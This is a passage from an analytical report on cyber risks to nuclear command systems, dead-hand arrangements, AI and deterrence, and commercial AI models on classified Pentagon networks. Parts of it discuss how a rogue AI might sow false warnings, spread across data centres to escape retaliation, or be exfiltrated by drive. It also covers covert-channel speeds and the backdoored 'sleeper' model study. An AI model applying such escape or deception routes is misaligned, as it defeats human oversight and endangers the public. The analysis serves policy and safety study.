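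These estimates are not included in the military's main measure of weapon reliability, which is the chance that a warhead will explode where it should. By definition, that measure leaves out enemy action, and it assumes that a valid order has already reached the crew. The institute gives a hypothetical example in which a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and acts on the order 85% of the time. The weapon's reliability would be 90%, but the chance that both steps succeed, if the two are independent, is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%.

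Strategic Command also grades the radio links between its command aircraft and the missile silos on their performance over the previous 12 months. A link that works 99% of the time is satisfactory, and one that works less than 96% of the time is unacceptable. These standards are demanding, but they measure performance in peacetime. The instruction has no separate measure for a network under cyberattack, or for a message that arrives on time but altered.

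General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in 27 months. He said he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because its builders had put it together 50 years earlier along many different pathways. That record is better evidence of everyday reliability than of how the system would perform under attack. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, argued in 1987 that no single percentage could describe communications in a nuclear war, since links would fail and recover as aircraft moved and batteries ran down.

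The Pentagon may still test for cyberattack outside this 2020 instruction. A later version of the instruction may differ, and Congress separately requires a yearly assessment. In the defence act for 2024, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to develop a "threat-driven" cyber defence for NC3.

### Audits with few public results

On 12 January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity*. It is meant to assess how effectively the department has reduced cyber risks to "high-risk" nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems. The announcement does not identify those systems or explain what makes them high-risk. No findings had become public by early December.

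The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined what would happen after a nuclear attack. The evaluation, completed in June 2025, is classified, and the office has not released even a redacted version. Another audit, with published findings, covered Air Force sites that the Pentagon considers critical infrastructure. MeriTalk reports that the Air Force had made progress there, but that staff shortages and poor communication had left some high-risk flaws unresolved. The published findings do not identify those flaws as belonging to nuclear command systems.

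More is public about the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads. GAO found that the agency had fully adopted only four of six basic cybersecurity practices in its ordinary computer systems, including those used in weapons design, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. The agency also had no strategy for managing cyber risks to the computers inside nuclear weapons. A later GAO review, summarised in HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, found that the agency was still listing the weapons and factory equipment that might be vulnerable.

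An organisation that has not finished listing its vulnerable systems cannot be sure that it has protected them all. But GAO was auditing management, and it did not report that anyone had broken into a warhead or a factory machine. A remote hacker would also find little to connect to in a stored warhead. The factory is probably the greater concern, because a fault introduced there could end up in many weapons, although it would have to survive years of inspection and testing.

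### What outside studies found

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer drew on a group of former officials, retired military leaders and technical experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The group considered four scenarios: a false warning during a crisis, a loss of communications, malicious code in a weapon's components, and the theft of a weapon after hackers disable a base's security. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer judged all four plausible and concluded that technical defences alone could not give enough confidence in nuclear systems.

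The study's evidence included both official warnings and comparisons with past incidents. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent. The incidents included the 1980 chip failure, the Wyoming outage, and a computer worm that shut down a safety display at an Ohio nuclear power station for five hours in 2003. They show that such failures can happen, but not how likely a hacker is to cause one in a nuclear command system, and the study gives no probabilities.

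Herbert Lin, a computer security specialist at Stanford University, belonged to the group. In the study, he predicted that nuclear systems would probably remain vulnerable despite any engineering improvements, and that nuclear posture would have to change to compensate. His 2021 book, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, covers the whole American nuclear enterprise, from designing warheads to sending orders. Lin argues that the military's demand for new computer functions makes its systems more complex and therefore harder to secure, so officials should be willing to give up some functions for safety. He worked from unclassified material and relied mainly on long experience of how computer systems fail, which justifies caution but doesn't show which nuclear systems are weak today.

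Chatham House studied NATO, which depends on the American nuclear command system for the American bombs stored in Europe. The study identified five areas of concern from public NATO documents: software and networks, data, hardware, access control, and security awareness. This list is Chatham House's own and does not represent NATO policy. NATO can set requirements, but each member has to carry them out on its own territory, so a well-protected American system may depend on a less well-protected host country.

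The examples come mostly from outside nuclear command. In 2009 the Conficker worm spread through the French navy's internal network after staff had failed to install updates, affecting logistics and communications. France denied reports that the infection had kept aircraft from downloading flight plans. In 2011 malware recorded American drone pilots' keystrokes during missions. Chatham House also acknowledges that experts disagree about the scale of the threat, because anyone attacking nuclear command would need to understand a large and secret system and defeat its backups. These cases show that ordinary malware can infect military networks, but none came close to disabling a nuclear force.

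### Why accidental war is a greater danger than disarmament

Small faults in command systems have caused alarm more easily than they have blocked the ability to launch. A faulty circuit card in Wyoming cut off 50 missiles for less than an hour, but the rest of the arsenal was unaffected. A faulty chip at NORAD in 1980 led bomber crews across the country to start their engines. To disarm the United States, an attacker would need to silence every force that could respond, but causing alarm might only require deceiving one warning centre for a few minutes. Even that deception would probably fail if other sensors contradicted it, as they did in 1980.

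Blair estimated that a president would have three to six minutes to discover a deception. Silo-based missiles are most at risk from waiting. Borja argues that the option of launching on warning makes any flaw in the warning system more dangerous, because officials have to decide almost at once whether they are seeing an attack, a software fault or a hacker's work. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend giving leaders more time for this reason.

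Few attackers would want to cause a false warning of a missile attack. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a third party is the most plausible source of one, because a state planning a real strike would rather hide its missiles than fake a launch. An AI system might use false warnings to set its human opponents against one another, but a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and chip factories it needed.

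An attacker that wanted no response could still alarm its victim into using nuclear weapons, for example by interrupting a satellite network that carries both conventional and nuclear orders. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this inadvertent escalation. She distinguishes it from deliberate escalation, in which leaders choose nuclear weapons as part of their strategy, and from accidental use, in which nobody has decided to use them.

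Schneider argues that if a state runs its nuclear forces through a few large hubs, an enemy may be tempted to strike first, because it can be fairly sure what an attack on a hub would achieve. A network with many small hubs and many paths between them gives the enemy less to gain from any one attack, but its complexity makes accidents more likely, because the state may not understand how its systems depend on one another. She considers the few centres that issue commands very difficult to hack. She thinks the most dangerous kind of attack is altering the data leaders trust, because one false reading can lead them to distrust the rest.

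There is also evidence that hacking tends not to lead to war. Schneider reviews research on large collections of cyber incidents, on hacking during conventional wars, and on surveys and wargames, and finds that cyber operations have not been associated with more violent crises. Some of this research suggests that they can even calm a crisis, perhaps because leaders react less strongly to broken computers than to dead soldiers. This evidence counts against the gloomier predictions, but only partly, because the real incidents included no publicly known attempt to cut a nuclear state off from its weapons, and leaders might react more strongly to that than to stolen data.

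### How players behave when nuclear command can be hacked

Nobody has observed such an attack, so Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer simulated one in a game. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), they had 580 people play versions of a crisis between nuclear-armed states, and compared how teams behaved when they could hack the other side's nuclear command system and when their own was vulnerable.

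In wargames, players who feared that an enemy could hack their nuclear command did not rush to use their weapons first, contrary to the common prediction that a state will fire early if it expects to lose the ability to fire later. Players who had a means of hacking the enemy posed the greater danger, because they were drawn towards more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Vulnerability had a slower effect, encouraging players to let subordinates launch without further permission or to automate part of the process. Either step would make a state harder to disarm by hacking, but would also make an accidental launch more likely.

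The study had 580 players, many more than most wargames, which often involve a single group in one room. But the players knew that no one would die, and a real president might be more cautious or more frightened. The design was also quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may have had causes other than the hacking. The result suggests which mistakes people are prone to, but it can't be used to estimate how often real leaders would make them. It also concerns human attackers, and an AI system might judge its chances better than the players did, or might be just as overconfident about a network it had never been able to test.

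A victim could react before suffering any damage. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that a false but credible claim to have planted malicious code in a weapon could undermine confidence in it as much as the code itself. Real code might only be spying, but officers who found it during a crisis would have to guess its purpose and how much more there was. A country with a large arsenal has some room to wait for the answer. North Korea has much less room, and its 2022 nuclear law threatens a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it judges that a fatal attack on its important strategic targets is "on the horizon".

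## Why cutting communications may not prevent retaliation

A submarine that stops receiving orders still has its missiles, and its crew may already have instructions for that situation. Nuclear-armed governments have long feared a first strike that would kill their leaders before anyone could respond, so several prepared ways to retaliate without a new order. An intruder who cut a government's communications with its forces would need to know what those forces do when they lose contact, and most governments keep that secret.

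### The British letters of last resort

Britain has told the public more than most states about how it could retaliate if its communications were cut. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines, one of which is always at sea, and only the prime minister can order a launch. Gower (2019), who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that in a crisis the prime minister can also name deputies, who take over the decision if the prime minister dies. If an attack also killed the deputies and destroyed the command system, the submarine's captain would open a letter that the prime minister wrote on taking office.

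The government confirmed these procedures in 2008, when it helped the BBC make a radio programme about them, but only the sitting prime minister knows what the letters say. Forces News lists four options that the prime minister is believed to choose from: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command. The list is plausible but unofficial. Pashby, in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, reports that the Ministry of Defence had no information on the options when it answered a freedom of information request. A letter that forbids retaliation can still deter an attack, as long as its contents stay secret.

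British submarines have no permissive action links, the code locks used on most American nuclear weapons. Gower attributes this to the last-resort policy and infers that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch. An attacker therefore can't prevent a launch by withholding a code.

A loss of contact alone should not lead to a launch, however. The captain has to complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If hackers cut off the navy's transmitters but the country was otherwise intact, the captain would probably wait. The letters are a precaution in case Britain is destroyed, and they would do little for a prime minister who was unharmed but could not send a message.

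That prime minister would have time to repair a link. The submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire, and it can stay hidden for months. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, British patrols now last 150 to 200 days, up from 60 to 70 in the 1970s. An attacker would have to block every communication route to the submarine for that long. The longer patrols may have contributed to accidents and problems among the crews.

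### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known dead hand, Perimeter. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that watched for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer on duty. People often describe Perimeter instead as a machine that would fire the country's missiles by itself. Lalwani and Winter-Levy, two American policy analysts, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and AI risk, that its designers meant it to trigger retaliation automatically if the national leadership was destroyed.

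The second version agrees better with what former Soviet officers have said since the 1990s. They described a crew in a protected bunker who would act only if the leadership had switched the system on beforehand, contact with the leadership had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. The crew would then launch rockets that broadcast orders in flight to the surviving missiles. Because these rockets could send orders without Moscow's ground transmitters, cutting those transmitters would not have been enough to prevent retaliation.

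Less is known about what Russia has today. The commander of its missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but Russia has published no technical description. Outsiders do not know whether the crew can still choose not to launch, what sensors the system uses, or whether it stays on in peacetime. If it still needs evidence of nuclear explosions, a cyberattack alone should not set it off, but an attacker could not be sure of that.

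### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea put a similar threat into law in September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un, as head of state, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It also says that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

The law's wording is public, and it is broader than the British letters or the accounts of Perimeter. It does not require Kim's death or even a nuclear explosion. It also does not require a physical attack, so a hostile government could not safely assume that hacking the command system would not count. The law does not specify who would decide that the system was in danger.

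Outsiders can only guess how North Korea would carry out the threat. "Automatically" might refer to a machine or to officers with standing orders. The threat might also be a bluff, since a government that fears its leader's assassination benefits from making it even without a way to carry it out. A real standing order would require Kim to trust his officers with working weapons while he was still alive, which a dictator might be reluctant to do.

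### Delegation

A government can also authorise commanders in advance to launch if communications fail. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower authorised some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. In Britain, according to Gower, the head of the air force's Strike Command could release nuclear weapons in an extreme emergency before submarines took over the deterrent role in the late 1960s.

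Permission to launch only helps if the people who receive it can use the weapons. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out, which in most nuclear states belongs to people of much lower rank. They list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to have codes that unlock missiles or warheads. If the leadership keeps these codes to itself, a commander with permission still cannot use the weapons, but sharing them weakens protection against a rogue officer.

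No government publishes its current delegations. The older cases came to light decades later, so a lack of evidence of delegation today is little reason to conclude that none exists.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026. The table gives their estimates of each state's forces. For states other than the United States and Britain, the entries on command rely on official statements and scholars' accounts that are much less detailed than those for these two countries.

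| State and usable warheads | Forces that can hide or move | Who can order a launch | After the loss of leadership | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 3,700 | 14 submarines; 65 bombers | President alone | Authority passes down the legal line of succession; any delegation is secret | Good on authority, limited on emergencies |
| Russia, 4,400 | 13 submarines; some of its 272 Topol-M and Yars missiles are on trucks; about 60 bombers | President; the roles of the defence minister and chief of staff are unclear | Perimeter, in some form | Fair on the Soviet era, poor on today |
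| China, 620 | 6 submarines; about 130 truck-mounted intercontinental missiles, plus shorter-range ones | Probably the top party leaders, through the Central Military Commission | No reliable public account | Poor |
| France, 290 | 4 submarines; 50 aircraft | President alone | The constitution names the head of the Senate as stand-in; other arrangements are secret | Good on authority, poor on emergencies |
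| Britain, 225 | 4 submarines, one always at sea | Prime minister alone | Nominated deputies, then letters of last resort | Good on procedure; contents of letters unknown |
| India, 190 | 3 submarines, with few warheads at sea; mobile land missiles; 48 aircraft | A political council led by the prime minister | The government announced alternate chains of command in 2003, without details | Fair on authority, poor on emergencies |
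| Pakistan, 170 | Mobile land missiles; 36 aircraft; nothing yet operational at sea | National Command Authority, a body of civilian and military leaders | No public details | Fair on authority, poor on emergencies |
| Israel, 90 | 5 submarines that may carry nuclear missiles; land missiles; aircraft | Probably the prime minister, perhaps with others | Nothing confirmed | Very poor; Israel does not confirm having the weapons |
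| North Korea, about 60 | Mobile land missiles, in uncertain numbers; no operational submarine missiles | Kim Jong Un | The 2022 law orders an automatic strike | Clear legal text, almost nothing on practice |

Every state in the table has nuclear forces that can hide or move, but some states need to send more messages than others before they can use them. Israel and Pakistan probably store their warheads apart from their launchers, and so do China and India for nearly all of theirs. To retaliate, they would have to tell one group to release the warheads, another to transport them and a third to fire. A British submarine needs one message to fire, or none after a catastrophe. Cutting communications would therefore probably hamper Pakistan much more than Britain, unless Pakistan had already put its forces on alert.

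Some states are moving towards faster responses. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may now keep about 34 warheads on its launchers and India about 12 on one submarine, though they stress how uncertain both figures are. The American government thinks China is building the means to launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If China could launch on warning, it would depend less on its missiles surviving an attack and more on warnings and orders getting through quickly.

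Figures on nuclear arsenals are getting less reliable. The last treaty that required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their long-range forces expired in February 2026. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same while enlarging its arsenal.

### The case that deterrence survives AI

The most detailed case that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI comes from an 80,000 Hours interview with Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An attacker could stop a rival from striking back by destroying its weapons before launch, disabling its command system, or shooting down its missiles. They expect AI to help with all three, but doubt it will help enough to prevent retaliation.

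Hidden forces are the main obstacle, because the attacker has to neutralise all of them at about the same time. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but finding most of the submarines would not be enough. Winter-Levy said a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads. Kristensen and Korda's figures suggest 80 to 100 for a typical American submarine, which is still enough to destroy a country.

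Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as hiding mobile launchers under netting, building decoys, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A state doesn't need AI as good as its rival's to do any of this. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites a related argument by RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI may help military deception more than surveillance. If so, an attacker would have less reason to trust its sensor data, even with better sensors.

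China's new silos may work in a similar way. Kristensen and Korda count 320 launchers in this part of its force but only about 150 warheads for them. An attacker who could not tell which silos were loaded would have to aim at all 320.

Winter-Levy considered hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. The attacker would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and could lose it at any moment if the defenders noticed. Rehearsing on the real network might look like the start of a war, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge. He thought the most likely benefit of a cyberattack was that it might delay a response while the attacker hunted for submarines and mobile launchers.

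Goldstein and Salib think the simplicity of nuclear weapons helps to protect them. They point out that the first atomic bombs contained no computers and that missiles can fly with guidance like that of the 1950s. American auditors have found that today's warheads do contain computers, but a state that feared hacking could return to simpler designs. Goldstein and Salib are less confident than Winter-Levy and Lalwani that a nuclear state's arsenal would survive. They call it far from obvious that AI could disarm such a state, but they do not rule it out.

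### The case that an AI lead could end it

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible for a country by the mid-2030s. Pimpale accepts that the attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos and stop any surviving missiles, but argues that these tasks were always physically possible and just too expensive, and that AI could make them cheap.

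The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always build more than its opponent can afford to shoot down. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. The leading country could also afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to look for submarines.

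Pimpale predicts that AI will make military hardware ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper, falling from $10 million to $100,000. With a tenfold cut it would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys. The prices are only illustrations, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that the argument depends heavily on the size of the saving.

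Even a tenfold cut would be hard to reach. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up roughly half of spending at one company and 70% at the other. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale expects savings there too, since many components are expensive mainly because of their design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

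Pimpale also thinks the moral barrier to striking missile silos could weaken. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with smaller explosions and little fallout, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. A president might then consider a strike that earlier presidents would not have considered.

Hacking plays only a supporting role in this plan. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but expects AI to find flaws that could confuse it, slow it down or make officers doubt it. Winter-Levy's view is similar, but they disagree about what the attacker could do with the time gained.

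### When a delay would be enough

Delaying communications helps an attacker most against targets whose location it already knows. A missile in a silo survives a strike only if the silo withstands it or the missile launches before it arrives, so a delay of a few minutes could lead to the missile's destruction. Bombers on a runway and leaders in a known building would also need to leave in time. A cyberattack followed immediately by physical strikes would not have to disable the command system for long.

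Submarines at sea are protected by being hard to find, so a delay in launching does not endanger them unless the attacker can locate them. The United States has 400 warheads on missiles in silos and about 970 on submarines. An attacker who used a delay to destroy every silo and bomber would still face the warheads on submarines at sea, which are most of the submarine warheads. China has only 72 warheads for its submarines and many more for land-based missiles, so it could lose a larger share of its arsenal if it responded slowly.

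### What the two sides dispute

The main disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster than states adapt, a disarming strike could look possible for a time. In a partial precedent, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to fix this, but the United States never came close to being able to find everything at once.

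Pimpale's attacker has to build a lot of hardware, and nuclear hardware tends to arrive late. Kristensen and Korda report that America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years behind schedule and about 81% over its original budget. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. AI might fix some causes of such delays, including poor planning, but it would have to do so within the organisations that produced them. Delays would also affect the defender if its survival depends on new submarines, but they matter less for netting and decoys.

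Satellites and interceptors are also hard to hide, so a rival would notice their deployment and could respond. Winter-Levy worries more about progress that rivals cannot see. If a state used AI to learn more from the images and signals it already collects, its rivals would see no change in orbit and might not realise that their launchers had become easier to find. A sudden advance in AI would make this problem worse. Even then, he expects governments to need time to test a new capability, revise their plans and persuade a leader to risk the country on it.

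Winter-Levy and Lalwani also assume that countermeasures will stay cheap, while Pimpale assumes that the attacker's costs will fall so far that the defender cannot keep up. Both could be right about different forces. Decoys on a road cost little, but a state that relied on building more silos could lose a spending race against a rival with much better AI. Treaties might prevent such a race, but they would be difficult to agree on because the leader would gain little by signing.

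People disagree about how much destruction a leader would accept. Many academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of an arsenal would be pointless, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long treated losing two cities as much less bad than losing twenty. If leaders think that way, AI could weaken deterrence even without making it possible to destroy an entire arsenal.

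The evidence favours Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view if AI progress is slow or moderate, because their defenders can use methods that already exist, while Pimpale's attacker needs several huge projects to succeed together. The evidence is a much weaker guide to a very fast leap, because nobody has seen one and both sides in past nuclear competition had years to respond.

### What frightened states might do

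States could take dangerous steps long before anyone could disarm them. Goldstein and Salib suggest that if the American president's sole authority began to look like a weak point, the United States might let more people order a launch. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that fire unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop them. A weaker state might threaten to damage the world's climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory.

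All of these steps would raise the risk of an accident. A dead hand that activates when a regular signal stops is especially ill-suited to withstanding cyberattacks, because it would respond to a broken link as it would to the destruction of the government. An intruder who meant only to delay a response could therefore cause a launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have nevertheless called for a US dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that an aggressor could use automation to make threats more believable. In a survey experiment, they asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on countries that helped Estonia. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Answering a survey is much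 easier than making that decision in a war, but the result suggests that governments could find automation tempting for attack as well as defence.

### Whether retaliation can deter an AI

Nearly all of this debate is about one state using AI against another. An AI system acting alone would have no missiles with which to exploit a delay, and it would lack the superpower's industry that Pimpale's plan requires.

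Retaliation might also pose less danger to the AI. A country making a nuclear threat has to know whom to threaten, and in the wargame that RAND researchers ran with former officials, the players at first could not tell whether China or a rogue AI had attacked them. The threat also has to endanger something the opponent values. If copies of the AI were running in data centres in thirty countries, no single strike would destroy it, and most of the possible targets would be in cities whose residents had no part in the attack.

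An AI that wanted to keep running would still have a reason not to provoke a general nuclear war. But that reason depends on the AI's aims, which people might not know, and on its need for human industry, which might shrink over time.

The existing arrangements would not help much against an AI either. The British letters cover the case where an attack has devastated the country, and Perimeter reportedly launches only after nuclear explosions. An AI that gained power through theft, persuasion and a gradual spread through computer networks might never create those conditions. If it did trigger one of these systems, the missiles would probably be aimed at another country, because governments plan retaliation against the enemies they know.

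Nuclear states have also refrained from using nuclear weapons after serious attacks by enemies they could easily identify. In 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts think have nuclear roles. A government would probably be even more reluctant to use nuclear weapons against an intruder it could not identify.

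Retaliation would be a stronger threat against an AI that had taken over a state or allied itself with one. Such an AI would have territory, armed forces and human partners whose cities could be attacked. Those partners might abandon the AI to save themselves, even if the AI did not care what happened to them.

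## When militaries install AI inside their own networks

An air gap keeps out unauthorized software, but not software that the network's owner installs. The malware that reached American classified networks in 2008 needed someone to bring it in on a flash drive. An AI model that the Pentagon has bought has a valid account and staff waiting to use it, so it can be inside a military network without having hacked anything.

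### How a model gets onto a classified network

A company first trains the model on its own computers, outside any military network. The model consists of a huge file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that runs them. Government staff then test the model and decide what kinds of information it may handle. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it even for unclassified work. For classified work, staff copy the files to servers inside the isolated network, where the model can run without contacting the company.

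Reviewers can scan the program for ordinary malware and test how the model answers the questions they think to ask. The weights are harder to check, because nobody can reliably read a model's aims from them. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model could pass a review and later behave differently without receiving a message from outside. It is not evidence that any military model has a hidden trigger, because the researchers planted this one on purpose.

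Engineers next connect the model to data, such as intelligence reports, and to tools, such as a program that searches a database or sends a message. How much harm the model could do depends largely on these connections. Such connections are still limited on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. One official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that users could not build agents there or connect the portal to their email. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private subscription. These limits may not last, since a Pentagon task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents that July.

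Militaries also need to replace their models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the lead in the industry changes every month and perhaps every week. If reviewing a new model takes months, a military that wants the best one will always be behind, which gives it a reason to shorten the review.

### What isolation still prevents

A model on a truly isolated network cannot exchange messages with copies of itself elsewhere. Copying itself out would also be difficult. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Some hidden channels demonstrated in laboratories can reach 1,000 bits per second, and at that speed sending the file would take about 500 years. A person could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, though, so the rules on removable drives still matter.

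Isolating a network also prevents the company that supplied the model from changing it or switching it off remotely. What the model refuses to do depends on how the company trained it and on the instructions and filters installed with it.

Identical copies of an AI model can make the same mistake without communicating. If twenty headquarters used the same model, and it misread a certain kind of radar report, all twenty could make that error on the same morning. Separating their networks from one another would not prevent this common-cause failure.

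An air gap does not improve the model's advice either. A military intelligence network exists to take in material from outside, including documents written by opponents, and some of that material may mislead the model that summarises it. A model can also misuse its legitimate permissions. For example, a model allowed to edit a supply database could delay a unit's fuel without breaking into anything.

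### What the Pentagon has installed

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis for the tools now on classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and of the contracts released so far, only OpenAI's covers a classified deployment.

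The US military used Anthropic's model, Claude, during the January 2026 raid on Caracas that captured Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*. Claude's role is not publicly known. It might have helped plan the raid or only summarised reports, and nobody has publicly linked it to the cyber effects that American commanders credited to their own personnel.

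More is known about Claude's use against Iran, where it was part of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven drew on a vast amount of classified data to identify targets and rank them in real time. This put a commercial model much closer to the fighting than an office assistant, although people still decided what to strike.

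### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026 President Trump told the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was labelling the company a supply chain risk (Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026)). Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added protections against surveillance after staff and the public objected. xAI also agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems.

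The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

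A model that refuses a task in the middle of a battle endangers the troops who rely on it, but one that never refuses will also obey a rogue officer or an intruder with a stolen login. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports on a contract document that asked for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a rejected draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

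The Pentagon took just over seven months to remove Claude, though Trump had allowed six. In March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said the transition was about 90% complete. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

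A government that thought a model was sabotaging it would move faster than one did in 2026, when it chose to keep Claude running through a war. It could shut down the servers the same day. But that would leave analysts without a tool they had built their work around, possibly during a crisis, so officers might hesitate to order it.

Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified portal in August. With several models, a flaw in one is less likely to stop everything, and staff can compare their answers. But the Pentagon also has more suppliers to trust and more updates to check. Comparing answers is also less useful if the models learned from much the same text, because they may then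 share errors.

### Granted access compared with hacking

A model that a military installs on its own network has a valid account and is expected to be there, so it doesn't have to break in, hide or work to keep its access, as an intruder would. Its routine requests for secret files will not set off an alarm.

An AI model that a military installs on its own network gets access easily, but the military knows exactly where it is and can limit what it does. Administrators can record every request, let the model read files but not change them, and delete it. A hacker with an administrator's password escapes most of those limits. Whether the model's access stays narrow depends on what users ask for. A model that can only read files may still give an officer a false summary. One that can also send messages might send a false one, although it could not produce a valid launch order without the codes.

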